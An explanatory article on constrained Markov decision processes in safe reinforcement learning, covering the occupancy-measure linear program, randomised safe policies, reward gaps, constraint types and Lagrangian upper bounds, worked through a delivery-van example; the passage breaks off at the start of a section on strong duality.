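# How much reward a safe policy is guaranteed to earn in a constrained Markov decision process

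## Constrained decision problems and the best safe policy

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which the decision-maker tries to maximise reward while keeping one or more expected costs within fixed budgets. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, give the example of an autonomous car that should reach its destination early while meeting safety requirements and a fuel limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) mentions a government that wants to slow a virus and keep the economy going. CMDPs are a standard way of stating safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error.

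A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is feasible if each expected cost stays within its budget, and Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such a policy safe. Safety in this sense depends only on average costs, not on reward. The natural benchmark for a safe policy's reward is the most that any safe policy could earn. When there are finitely many states and actions and the probabilities are known, a linear program computes that maximum.

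### States, actions, costs and budgets

At each step the process is in some state $s$, and the decision-maker picks an action $a$, which yields a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the process to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\mu$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. More generally, these probabilities may depend on the step number or on everything that has happened so far. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a randomised one may choose between actions at random.

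There are two common ways to add up the rewards. With a finite horizon the process stops after $H$ steps, and the expected total reward is

$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

With discounting the process runs forever, but a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much, for some discount factor $\gamma$ with $0\le\gamma<1$:

$$V^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right].$$

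One can also read discounting as a random ending. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) describes an outside event that may end the process at any step, with the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the process survives each step. Chow and colleagues instead use an undiscounted total that runs until the process reaches a terminal state.

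Costs work exactly like rewards. For each of $m$ cost functions $c_i$, the expected total cost $C_i^\pi$ is the same sum with $c_i$ in place of $r$, and it comes with a budget $b_i$. The problem is then

$$V^*=\max_\pi V^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i^\pi\le b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

The number $V^*$ is the safe optimum. Papers write the problem in different forms, but a change of sign turns one into another. Kalagarla and colleagues minimise an objective cost where others maximise a reward, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* requires extra rewards to stay above thresholds.

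A small delivery problem shows all the quantities that matter. A van makes one trip and has three options:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Slow route | 4 | 0.1 |
| Fast route | 10 | 0.5 |

The budget is 0.2. If we read the cost as the chance of breaking the parcel, the fast route breaks it half the time. Waiting and the slow route are each safe on their own, but the fast route is not. The best safe policy earns more than 4, which is the most either safe action earns on its own, and the general solution method shows why.

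### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The difficulty with searching over policies directly is that the expected reward depends on the action probabilities in a tangled way: a change in one state alters how often the process visits all the others. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, avoids this with a different unknown. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, in expectation, the policy leads to each state-action pair. In the discounted case it is

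$$x(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a finite horizon there is one such measure per step, and $x_h(s,a)$ is simply the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$.

Rewards and costs are now plain weighted sums:

$$V^\pi=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad C_i^\pi=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a).$$

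Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since visits have to come from somewhere. The visits to a state must equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. These are the flow equations, one for each state $s$:

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

In the finite-horizon version the first step has $\sum_a x_1(s,a)=\mu(s)$, and each later step takes its inflow from the step before.

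The flow equations turn out to be the only restriction. Any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them belongs to some policy, and the policy is easy to read off:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{b}x(s,b)},$$

with any choice at all in states that the process never visits. So the whole problem becomes: choose $x\ge 0$ to maximise $\sum x(s,a)r(s,a)$, subject to the flow equations and to $\sum x(s,a)c_i(s,a)\le b_i$ for each cost. Everything in it is linear. It has one unknown per state-action pair (per step as well, if the horizon is finite), one equation per state and one inequality per budget, and a standard solver returns both $V^*$ and a policy that attains it. Borkar, in *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*, describes the step as recasting a dynamic problem as a static one over a convex set of measures.

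Could a cleverer policy, one that remembers the whole past, beat the answer? *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short proof that it could not. Take any policy, however complicated, and compute its occupancy measure $x$. Build a memoryless policy $\pi'$ from $x$ with the formula above. Write $d(s)=\sum_a x(s,a)$ for the visits to each state and $P_{\pi'}$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi'$. The flow equations then read

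$$d=\mu+\gamma\, d\,P_{\pi'}.$$

Because $\gamma<1$, this equation has exactly one solution, and the visits under $\pi'$ also solve it. The two policies therefore visit every state and take each action there equally often, so they have the same expected reward and the same expected costs. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) uses the same matching result for much more general, possibly continuous, state spaces. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* treats countably many states and actions, where the linear program has infinitely many unknowns and one has to approximate it.

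Many authors multiply the discounted occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1. The budgets then need the same factor, as in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the scaled measure but leaves the budgets unscaled in its linear program. Taken literally with $\gamma=0.99$, that program would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

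The program also requires the transition probabilities, and it grows with the number of states. Chow and colleagues cite these as reasons CMDPs were slow to catch on in reinforcement learning, where the model is often unknown and the state space is often huge.

### Why the best safe policy may have to randomise

The delivery problem has one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the three probabilities of waiting, going slowly and going fast. They must be non-negative and add up to 1. The linear program maximises $4x_{\text{slow}}+10x_{\text{fast}}$ subject to $0.1x_{\text{slow}}+0.5x_{\text{fast}}\le 0.2$.

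Plot each action as a point, with cost along the bottom and reward up the side. Drawing lots between actions reaches any point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.1, 4) and (0.5, 10). Its upper edge climbs steeply from waiting to the slow route, then less steeply from the slow route to the fast one, at 15 units of reward per unit of cost. The budget line at 0.2 meets that second stretch at a height of $4+0.1\times15=5.5$. The van gets there by taking the slow route with probability 0.75 and the fast route with probability 0.25:

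$$0.75\times0.1+0.25\times0.5=0.2,\qquad 0.75\times4+0.25\times10=5.5.$$

The slow route alone leaves half the budget unused. No single action can use up the rest, but choosing between routes at random can. The van then takes a route with a cost of 0.5, well over the budget, on one trip in four. The policy is still safe because the constraint applies to the expected cost before the route is drawn.

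In large problems too, the occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Without a budget, some corner is always optimal, so an ordinary Markov decision process never needs randomisation. A budget cuts through the polytope and creates new corners, which generally lie between old ones. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove for a broad class of problems that with $J$ constraints, some optimal policy mixes at most $J+1$ deterministic ones. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound by counting only the constraints that bind at the optimum. If those span $r$ dimensions, $r+1$ policies are enough.

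Such a mixture draws one deterministic policy at the outset and sticks to it, whereas the memoryless policy from the linear program draws an action afresh at each visit to a state. By the matching argument, either can replace the other without changing expected reward or cost. Routledge's contents list for Altman's book includes a section called "Number of Randomizations", and counting equations gives a bound on that number. A corner solution of a linear program has at most as many positive entries as there are constraints. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, which accounts for its flow equation, so $m$ budgets leave room for at most $m$ extra actions in total. With a single budget, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. The van example shows that one constraint can be enough to require randomisation, although Kushwaha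 and colleagues connect it with having several.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a second example, with two states, left and right. In the left state, staying earns a reward of 0 and scores 0 on a second measure, while moving right earns 1 but scores −1. The right state gives 1 on both measures. Only the first step counts ($\gamma=0$), and the expected score on the second measure must not be negative. The process starts on the left with probability $\beta>0.5$, so always moving right breaks the constraint. The best safe policy stays with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$ and otherwise moves, for an expected reward of $2(1-\beta)$. The only safe deterministic policy always stays and earns $1-\beta$, half as much. As $\beta$ falls toward one half, the randomised policy approaches the best reward possible without any constraint, while the deterministic policy still earns the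 least of any policy.

The best probability of staying in the left state also depends on $\beta$. It is 0.75 at $\beta=0.8$ and one third at $\beta=0.6$, even though the state itself is the same. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting point, but here the best choice in a state depends on how likely the agent was to end up there.

This means that backward induction, the usual solution method, can fail. It finds the best action at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. Suppose the van has a parcel to deliver on only half of all days and the budget of 0.2 applies to the average over all days. The van can then use 0.4 on a delivery day, so it should take the fast route with probability 0.75 instead of 0.25. The delivery day itself is unchanged, but the idle days have freed some budget, which backward induction cannot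 take into account because it considers only what follows from the current state. Kalagarla and colleagues note that the optimality equations behind the method no longer hold. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a problem with limits on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from any state the plan reaches.

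There are practical objections to lotteries. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that if a die decides what each customer sees on a website, the operator will face questions about accountability, reproducibility and explanation. Controlled pseudorandom numbers help with reproducibility but not with accountability or explanation. But requiring a deterministic policy changes the problem and lowers the best attainable reward in the delivery example from 5.5 to 4.

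### The cost of the constraint and the reward gap

With no budget, the van would take the fast route every time and earn 10. The safe optimum is 5.5, so the constraint lowers the best possible reward by 4.5, and no safe policy can recover that loss. The slow route earns 4. Its reward gap is the 1.5 by which it falls short of the safe optimum, and switching to the best safe policy would remove it.

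| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Slow route | 4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Wait 60%, fast route 40% | 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Slow route 75%, fast route 25% | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Fast route | 10 | 0.5 | not safe |

The slow route earns 6 less than the unconstrained optimum of 10, and three quarters of that shortfall comes from the budget. Someone who compares only these two rewards may blame the algorithm for all of it. Someone could also wrongly blame the budget. If it rose to 0.5, the constraint would no longer reduce the best achievable reward, and the whole shortfall of 6 would be due to the policy. A policy that uses the entire budget isn't necessarily better, since the one in the third row incurs twice the cost of the slow route and earns the same reward.

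A guarantee puts a limit on the reward gap without measuring it exactly. An additive guarantee has the form

$$V^\pi\ge V^*-\varepsilon,$$

and a ratio guarantee, for rewards that cannot be negative, has the form

$$V^\pi\ge\alpha V^*,\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The slow route satisfies the first with $\varepsilon=1.5$ and the second with $\alpha=4/5.5$, about 0.73. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises $\varepsilon$ to 15 but leaves $\alpha$ unchanged. Adding 10 to the reward of every action leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged but raises $\alpha$ to 14/15.5, about 0.90, even though the van drives no better than before. The strength of an additive guarantee also depends on the length of the problem. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 is a good result over a thousand steps but guarantees nothing over a single step.

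Neither form gives a reward floor, meaning a number that the policy's reward provably reaches, unless one also knows $V^*$ or a lower bound on it. It also matters whether the policy stays within the budget. Kalagarla and colleagues call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal if its objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value and each cost is at most $\varepsilon$ over its limit. Allowing this excess is called relaxed feasibility; strict feasibility allows none. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a van that takes each route half the time would pass the relaxed test. Its cost of 0.3 exceeds the limit, and it earns 7, more than any safe policy can.

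### Kinds of constraint

The budgets so far limit an expected total cost, but safety requirements can take other forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven. Each form allows a different set of policies, so each has its own safe optimum and reward gaps. Expected total cost is the most convenient form because the linear program can solve problems that use it. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that these problems can be solved in polynomial time when randomised policies are allowed, and that problems with the other main types of constraint are computationally hard in general.

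An expected total can hide a dangerous moment. If the budget is one expected visit to a hazardous area over ten steps, a policy may be inside it with certainty at step five. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, limit the state probabilities at every step instead. They have in mind a group of vehicles searching a disaster area, where safety rules restrict the chance of finding a vehicle in certain regions at any given time. If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities of being in each state at step $t$, the constraint is

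$$B\,p_t\le d\quad\text{for every }t,$$

with a matrix $B$ and a vector of limits $d$. In the simplest case each state has its own ceiling. Such limits tie together the decisions in different states, because all the policy's choices at one step jointly determine where the process is likely to be at the next. As functions of the action probabilities the constraints are not even convex. In terms of occupancy measures they are linear, since the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$ is $\sum_a x_t(s,a)$, so for a known starting distribution they fit into the linear program.

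A limit on the probability of failure concerns whole runs. It requires that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state be at most some $\delta$:

$$\Pr_\pi\left[\,s_h\text{ is unsafe for at least one }h\,\right]\le\delta.$$

This probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe visits, as Wachi and colleagues show by adding up the probabilities at each step. A designer can therefore keep the failure probability at or below $\delta$ by limiting the expected number of visits to $\delta$. However, this limit can exclude policies whose failure probability is acceptable. For example, a policy that enters the unsafe region in one run out of ten and then stays for five steps has a failure probability of 0.1 but 0.5 expected unsafe visits, so it meets a limit of 0.2 on failure probability but not on visits. If only the first entry has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the expected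 total cost equals the failure probability. With $\gamma=0.99$, a failure at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of a failure, so the discounted cost understates the risk.

The strictest requirement is that, with probability 1, every step satisfies $c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi$ for a fixed threshold $\xi$. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque limit, since exceeding it once may ruin the hardware. A related version requires the total cost of every run to stay within the budget. According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints of this kind usually achieve more safety but less reward than constraints on averages.

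If the delivery costs are treated as probabilities of breaking the parcel, limiting the failure probability to 0.2 gives the same safe optimum as before, 5.5, because one trip can break at most one parcel. If no breakage is acceptable, the van has to wait, so the safe optimum is 0 and the reward gap for waiting falls from 5.5 to 0.

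## Why meeting a safety constraint guarantees no reward

Whether a policy is safe depends only on its costs, so replacing every reward by its negative leaves the same policies safe. But it also makes the best safe policy the worst, so knowing that a policy is safe doesn't tell us where its reward falls between the best and worst safe policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this separation of reward and cost as deliberate. A method that stops optimizing reward early, or never optimizes it, can produce a policy that is safe but nearly worthless.

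### The worst safe policy

The linear program that gives the safe optimum also gives the lowest reward of any safe policy, if one minimises instead of maximising:

$$V_{\min}=\min_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le b_i\ \text{ for each } i.$$

Every safe policy earns at least $V_{\min}$, and the solution describes a safe policy that earns exactly this much, so $V_{\min}$ is the highest reward floor that holds for all safe policies. In the delivery example the program minimises $4x_{\text{slow}}+10x_{\text{fast}}$. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero if the van always waits, so the floor is 0.

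Safe policies can also earn any reward between the floor and the safe optimum. In the van's triangle of costs and rewards, the budget excludes every point with a cost above 0.2, and the remaining points include every reward from 0 to 5.5. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the achievable totals form a convex shape, as they do here, in any finite problem where the process never returns to an earlier state, however many totals the agent tracks.

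The floor isn't always this low. If the van had to make a delivery, waiting would not be an option, and the worst safe policy would be the slow route, which earns 4. A budget can even raise the floor when low-reward actions are also high-cost. If the van could take a reckless detour with reward −5 and cost 1, the worst policy without a budget would earn −5. A budget of 0.2 would permit the detour on at most one trip in five, so no safe policy would earn less than −1 on average. Finding the floor in either case requires knowing the rewards.

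### Doing nothing

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that the best policy for safety alone is often extremely conservative, such as staying put. An idle action with no cost meets any nonnegative budget. If the van waits on a thousand trips in a row, it incurs no cost but earns 5,500 less in total than the best safe policy would on average.

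Designers often want a safe idle action, since a learning agent needs something it can do safely before it knows anything else. Where standing still is dangerous, as for an aircraft in flight, a policy cannot meet the safety constraint by idling and earning no reward.

### Entering a dead end

An absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. Suppose one such state has reward 0 and cost 0, while an agent anywhere else could safely earn 1 per step. A policy that enters the absorbing state after $k$ steps earns $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ and forgoes

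$$\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that waits can still start working later, but one that enters the absorbing state cannot. With $\gamma=0.99$, entering at once loses the full 100, entering after 10 steps loses about 90, and entering after 100 steps loses about 37. A policy can therefore agree with the best one in every state except the first and lose everything. If the agent slips into the absorbing state with probability just 0.01 after each step, its expected total falls from 100 to about 50, while its cost stays at zero throughout.

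A different definition of safety can exclude dead ends. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can still get home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. They simulated a rover on a map of Mars, two kilometres by one, for 15,000 steps. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. They measured how much it learned about the terrain by the fall in the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of its height map:

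| Required probability of getting home | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable result, since removing it only adds policies to choose from, but the unconstrained rover was not following the best policy. It used an exploration rule that assumes the agent can recover from any mistake, which was false of the crater. The requirement helped by ruling out such dead ends. An ordinary cost budget would rule them out only if the designer had given craters a cost.

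### Staying where safety is already certain

Checking for a safe return can itself reduce reward. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy in their sense exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. They therefore impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, and describe the result as "guaranteed safe, but potentially suboptimal". In one of their small grid worlds, a move has a 0.2 probability of cutting off the way back, but their method estimates it as 0.4. If the agent had to be able to return with probability 0.7, the method would rule the move out, although the true probability of return is 0.8.

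Wachi and Sui address the reward as well. In their setting each state has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. The agent begins in states that it knows to be safe and assumes that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If measurements show that $g(s)$ is at least $l$, then a state at distance $d$ is certainly safe when

$$l-L\,d\ge h.$$

The agent adds such states to its certified region if it can reach them and come back. Once the region stops growing, the agent maximises reward inside it. The theorem guarantees with high probability that, after a limited number of steps, the agent's reward is close to optimal, but only compared with policies that stay within the region it can safely learn from its starting states.

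This benchmark can be far below the safe optimum. Take $h=0$ and $L=0.1$ per cell, and suppose a passage several cells long leads to a valuable area. Every cell in the passage has a safety value of 0.05 and is therefore safe. From the first cell, the agent can conclude only that the next has a value of at least −0.05, which is below $h$, and more measurements will not help. If the near side gives a reward of 1 per step and the far side gives 10, the agent can meet the theorem's guarantee and still earn, over a long run, about a tenth of what a safe policy with a full map would earn. If unsafe ground completely surrounds the valuable area, no safe policy can reach it, and the lost reward is an effect of the constraint instead of part of the reward gap.

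Wachi and Sui tested five learning methods on a Martian terrain map, and none of them took an unsafe action. Their rewards ranged from 0.34 to 0.81 of what an agent with full knowledge of the map earned. The method that earned the least expands the safe region without regard to reward. Wachi and Sui's own method earned 0.49 when it explored until its safety estimates had converged, and 0.78 when it stopped as soon as further exploration could no longer increase its reward. A variant with a looser stopping rule, which they have not proved to be near-optimal, earned 0.81. These totals cover the whole episode, so they reflect the reward that the agents gave up while exploring.

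In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the statistical model with one that needs much less computation. On Martian terrain, their policy earned a mean reward of 0.981, against 0.567 for Wachi and Sui's method with early stopping. They attribute the difference to the larger region that their method certified. Their theorem guarantees that the policy's total discounted reward is within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of that of the best policy restricted to the safe space, where $\bar\beta$ is an error tolerance that must exceed 0.08 in their experiments. With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, the permitted gap is more than 16, while a steady reward of 0.981 per step gives a discounted total of about 98.

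The set of safe policies can also contain isolated regions. *BOATS* (2024), on controlling thermoacoustic systems, gives a numerical example with one adjustable parameter and two safe ranges, from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting is 14, but a safe optimiser that starts in the lower range finds only the best setting there, because it would have to test unsafe settings to reach the upper range. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. The paper limits expected total cost, as in a standard CMDP, and proves near-optimality only against policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path of policies that are safe with some margin. A better safe policy may exist outside that set, so the reward can fall far below the safe optimum.

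In a finite CMDP with randomised policies, the safe occupancy measures form a convex set, so they cannot split into disconnected regions. The safe set can be disconnected when the designer allows only certain policies, such as deterministic controllers with a few parameters. *GoSafe* (2021) describes a robot-learning method that explores the safe region around its starting point, then looks for others by sampling controller settings from the whole range, because another region may contain a better optimum.

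### Ratios depend on where zero is

Adding a constant to every reward raises the ratio of a policy's reward to the optimum without improving the policy, as the slow route showed. With 100 added in the delivery example, even a van that never leaves the depot earns 95% of the optimum, 100 out of 105.5. A large enough constant brings the ratio for any safe policy arbitrarily close to 1. Subtracting a constant lowers the ratio. With 4 taken off every reward, the slow route scores 0% instead of 73%. A ratio guarantee therefore means little unless zero reward has a fixed meaning. Wachi and Sui assume that all rewards are positive, and their figures of 0.34 to 0.81 depend on that scale.

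One remedy is to measure from the worst safe policy:

$$\frac{V^\pi-V_{\min}}{V^*-V_{\min}}.$$

Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the slow route's score of 0.73 on this measure. The worst safe policy always scores 0, so a safety constraint alone cannot guarantee a positive score.

If the problem has an absorbing state, the constant must be added to the reward there too. Adding 1 to the reward for each step outside that state, but not inside it, would change which policies are best, because entering it early would then forfeit more reward.

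### Adding a constraint on reward

The direct way to guarantee a minimum reward is to add the constraint $V^\pi\ge R$. This constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, so it can be added to the linear program like any budget constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel list a minimum expected reward among the constraints their framework can handle, but their expectation is based on the agent's beliefs about the environment, so the floor is only as reliable as those beliefs.

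As long as $R\le V^*$, the new condition leaves the safe optimum unchanged but rules out policies that earn less than $R$, so a method that guarantees only a feasible policy now also guarantees a reward of at least $R$. However, the designer can no longer fall back on waiting, which leaves the whole budget of 0.2 unused. With $R=4$, no permitted policy can leave more than 0.1 unused, and with $R=5$ no more than about 0.03. At $R=5.5$ only the best safe policy is feasible, and at $R=6$ none is. Setting $R$ high but achievable therefore requires a good estimate of $V^*$. The condition also applies only to the average reward. A van that waits on 60% of trips and takes the fast route on the rest meets $R=4$ but usually delivers nothing.

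Dima and colleagues go further and do not maximise anything, because maximising a badly specified reward can lead to extreme behaviour. The user specifies an acceptable set of expected totals, for example ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, and the algorithm finds a policy whose totals fall in that set, if such a policy exists. The agent can use the remaining freedom to act cautiously, but the method gives it no incentive to earn more than the target.

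### Minimising cost for a required reward

One can also turn the problem around and look for the lowest cost that achieves a given reward. For the van, the answers lie on the same upper edge of the triangle:

| Required reward | Cheapest policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Slow route | 0.1 |
| 5.5 | Slow route 75%, fast route 25% | 0.2 |
| 7 | Slow route 50%, fast route 50% | 0.3 |
| 10 | Fast route | 0.5 |

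The reward is now certain to reach the target, but the cost has no limit. At a target of 7, the lowest-cost policy exceeds the old budget by 50%. This formulation suits problems in which failing at the task is worse than exceeding the budget. *Minimizing Cost Rather Than Maximizing Reward in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Witter and Hellerstein, 2024) gives the example of reintroducing an endangered species, where a fixed budget might end the project while the species is still critically endangered.

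They study an agent that manages many independent processes at once and needs a total reward of at least $R$ at every step. They point out that an agent can always meet a budget by acting less, but cannot be sure of meeting a reward target when rewards are random. Even approximately solving the problem with a reward target is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm. The version with a budget is PSPACE-hard too. The linear program still works when the constraint is on an expected total in a single CMDP of moderate size.

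A badly chosen target can let inaction back in. Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, require the agent to reach its goal with the highest possible probability and minimise discounted cost. In their example, the agent can wait for free or go to the goal at a cost of 1. If it goes with probability $\delta$ at each step and the discount factor is $\beta$, its expected cost is

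$$\frac{\delta}{1-\beta(1-\delta)}.$$

For any positive $\delta$, the agent is certain to arrive eventually. With $\beta=0.9$, a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives a cost of about 0.09 and an average wait of 100 steps before the agent goes. A $\delta$ of 0.001 lowers the cost to about 0.01 and raises the average wait to 1,000 steps. The cost approaches zero as $\delta$ shrinks, but at $\delta=0$ the agent never arrives, so no policy is optimal. Postponing the task helps the agent because discounting reduces the cost of a late arrival, while all arrivals count equally toward the requirement. A deadline would prevent this, as would a target for reward discounted at the same rate as the cost.

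## Upper bounds that show how far a safe policy is from the best

Simulating a policy gives an estimate of its reward. The reward gap also depends on the safe optimum, and the linear program that computes it becomes impractical when there are very many states. An upper bound on the safe optimum is often enough. If a safe policy earns 4 and no safe policy can earn more than 6, its reward gap is at most 2 and it earns at least two thirds of the safe optimum. The usual way to get such a bound is to remove the budget and instead subtract a penalty for cost from the reward.

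### Replacing the budget with a price

Suppose each unit of cost carries a price $\lambda\ge0$, paid in reward. The Lagrangian of a policy is its reward plus the value of its unused budget at that price:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi+\lambda\,(b-C^\pi).$$

A safe policy has no negative unused budget, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. An unsafe policy pays for every unit over the budget, but nothing rules it out. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the largest Lagrangian of any policy, safe or unsafe. It can never be below the safe optimum:

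$$V^*=\max_{\pi\text{ safe}}V^\pi\ \le\ \max_{\pi\text{ safe}}L(\pi,\lambda)\ \le\ \max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)=D(\lambda).$$

The first inequality holds because the Lagrangian adds a non-negative amount to the reward of each safe policy, and the second because the last maximum is taken over more policies. This result, called weak duality, holds for every non-negative multiplier. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$ and adds a term $\lambda_i(b_i-C_i^\pi)$ to the Lagrangian.

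With one budget and discounting, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda)=\lambda b+\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,c(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

Kushwaha and colleagues call $r-\lambda c$ the penalised reward. For a fixed $\lambda$, the maximum is the optimal value of an ordinary Markov decision process with that reward. Backward induction and the other standard methods therefore work again, with only the reward changed.

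For the van, the penalised rewards are 0 for waiting, $4-0.1\lambda$ for the slow route and $10-0.5\lambda$ for the fast route. $D(\lambda)$ is the largest of these plus $0.2\lambda$. The last two columns give what each bound proves about the slow route, which earns 4:

| Price λ | Best action at that price | D(λ) | Reward gap is at most | Certified ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast route | 10 | 6 | 40% |
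| 10 | Fast route | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| 15 | Slow or fast route | 5.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 20 | Slow route | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 40 | Wait or slow route | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The certified ratio is $V^\pi/D(\lambda)$. If the policy's reward is not negative and $D(\lambda)$ is positive, the policy provably earns at least this fraction of the safe optimum. The slow route actually earns 73% of the safe optimum, and every value of $\lambda$ except 15 guarantees a smaller fraction. At $\lambda = 0$, $D$ is the best reward with no budget, so the bound on the reward gap also includes all the reward lost to the constraint.

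A single run of the solver gives an upper bound for every budget $b$. At $\lambda=15$ the best penalised reward is 2.5, so no policy with an expected cost of at most $b$ can earn more than $2.5+15b$. For a budget of 0.3 this bound is 7, which equals the safe optimum. For a budget of 0.05 the bound is 3.25, but the safe optimum is only 2, and $\lambda=40$ would give a tighter bound.

With one budget, a good $\lambda$ is easy to find, because $D$ is convex and its slope at $\lambda$ is the unused budget of the policy the solver returns. At $\lambda = 10$ the solver returns the fast route, which exceeds the budget by 0.3, so raising $\lambda$ lowers the bound. At $\lambda = 20$ it returns the slow route, which leaves 0.1 unused, so reducing $\lambda$ lowers the bound. The best value is $\lambda = 15$, where both routes are optimal.

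*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) points out that $D$ has no well-defined gradient where several policies tie, and that primal-dual methods, which alternately update the policy and $\lambda$, tend to produce policies that oscillate. A solver can therefore find the best safe reward without finding a policy that earns it. At $\lambda=15$, $D$ equals that reward exactly, but the solver may return the fast route, which is unsafe, or the slow route, which has a reward gap of 1.5.

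Operations researchers use the same technique on problems too large to solve exactly. *Multi-gear bandits, partial conservation laws, and indexability* (2026) relaxes the problem of running many projects at once to a CMDP. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, the CMDP splits into one small problem per project. *Latency-Aware Bid Acceptance under Operational Feasibility* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses a related bound to judge policies for accepting freight loads. Applying a Lagrange multiplier to the constraint that links the trucks made the bound 20.7% tighter than a simpler one in one scenario and 39.3% tighter in another. Lowering a bound by 20.7% raises every policy's certified ratio by about 26% without changing the policies. These bounds assume knowledge of all future loads, so even the best policy without that knowledge may fall short of them.

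### When the best bound is exact

Strong duality holds when the lowest of these upper bounds equals the safe optimum:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda)=V^*.$$

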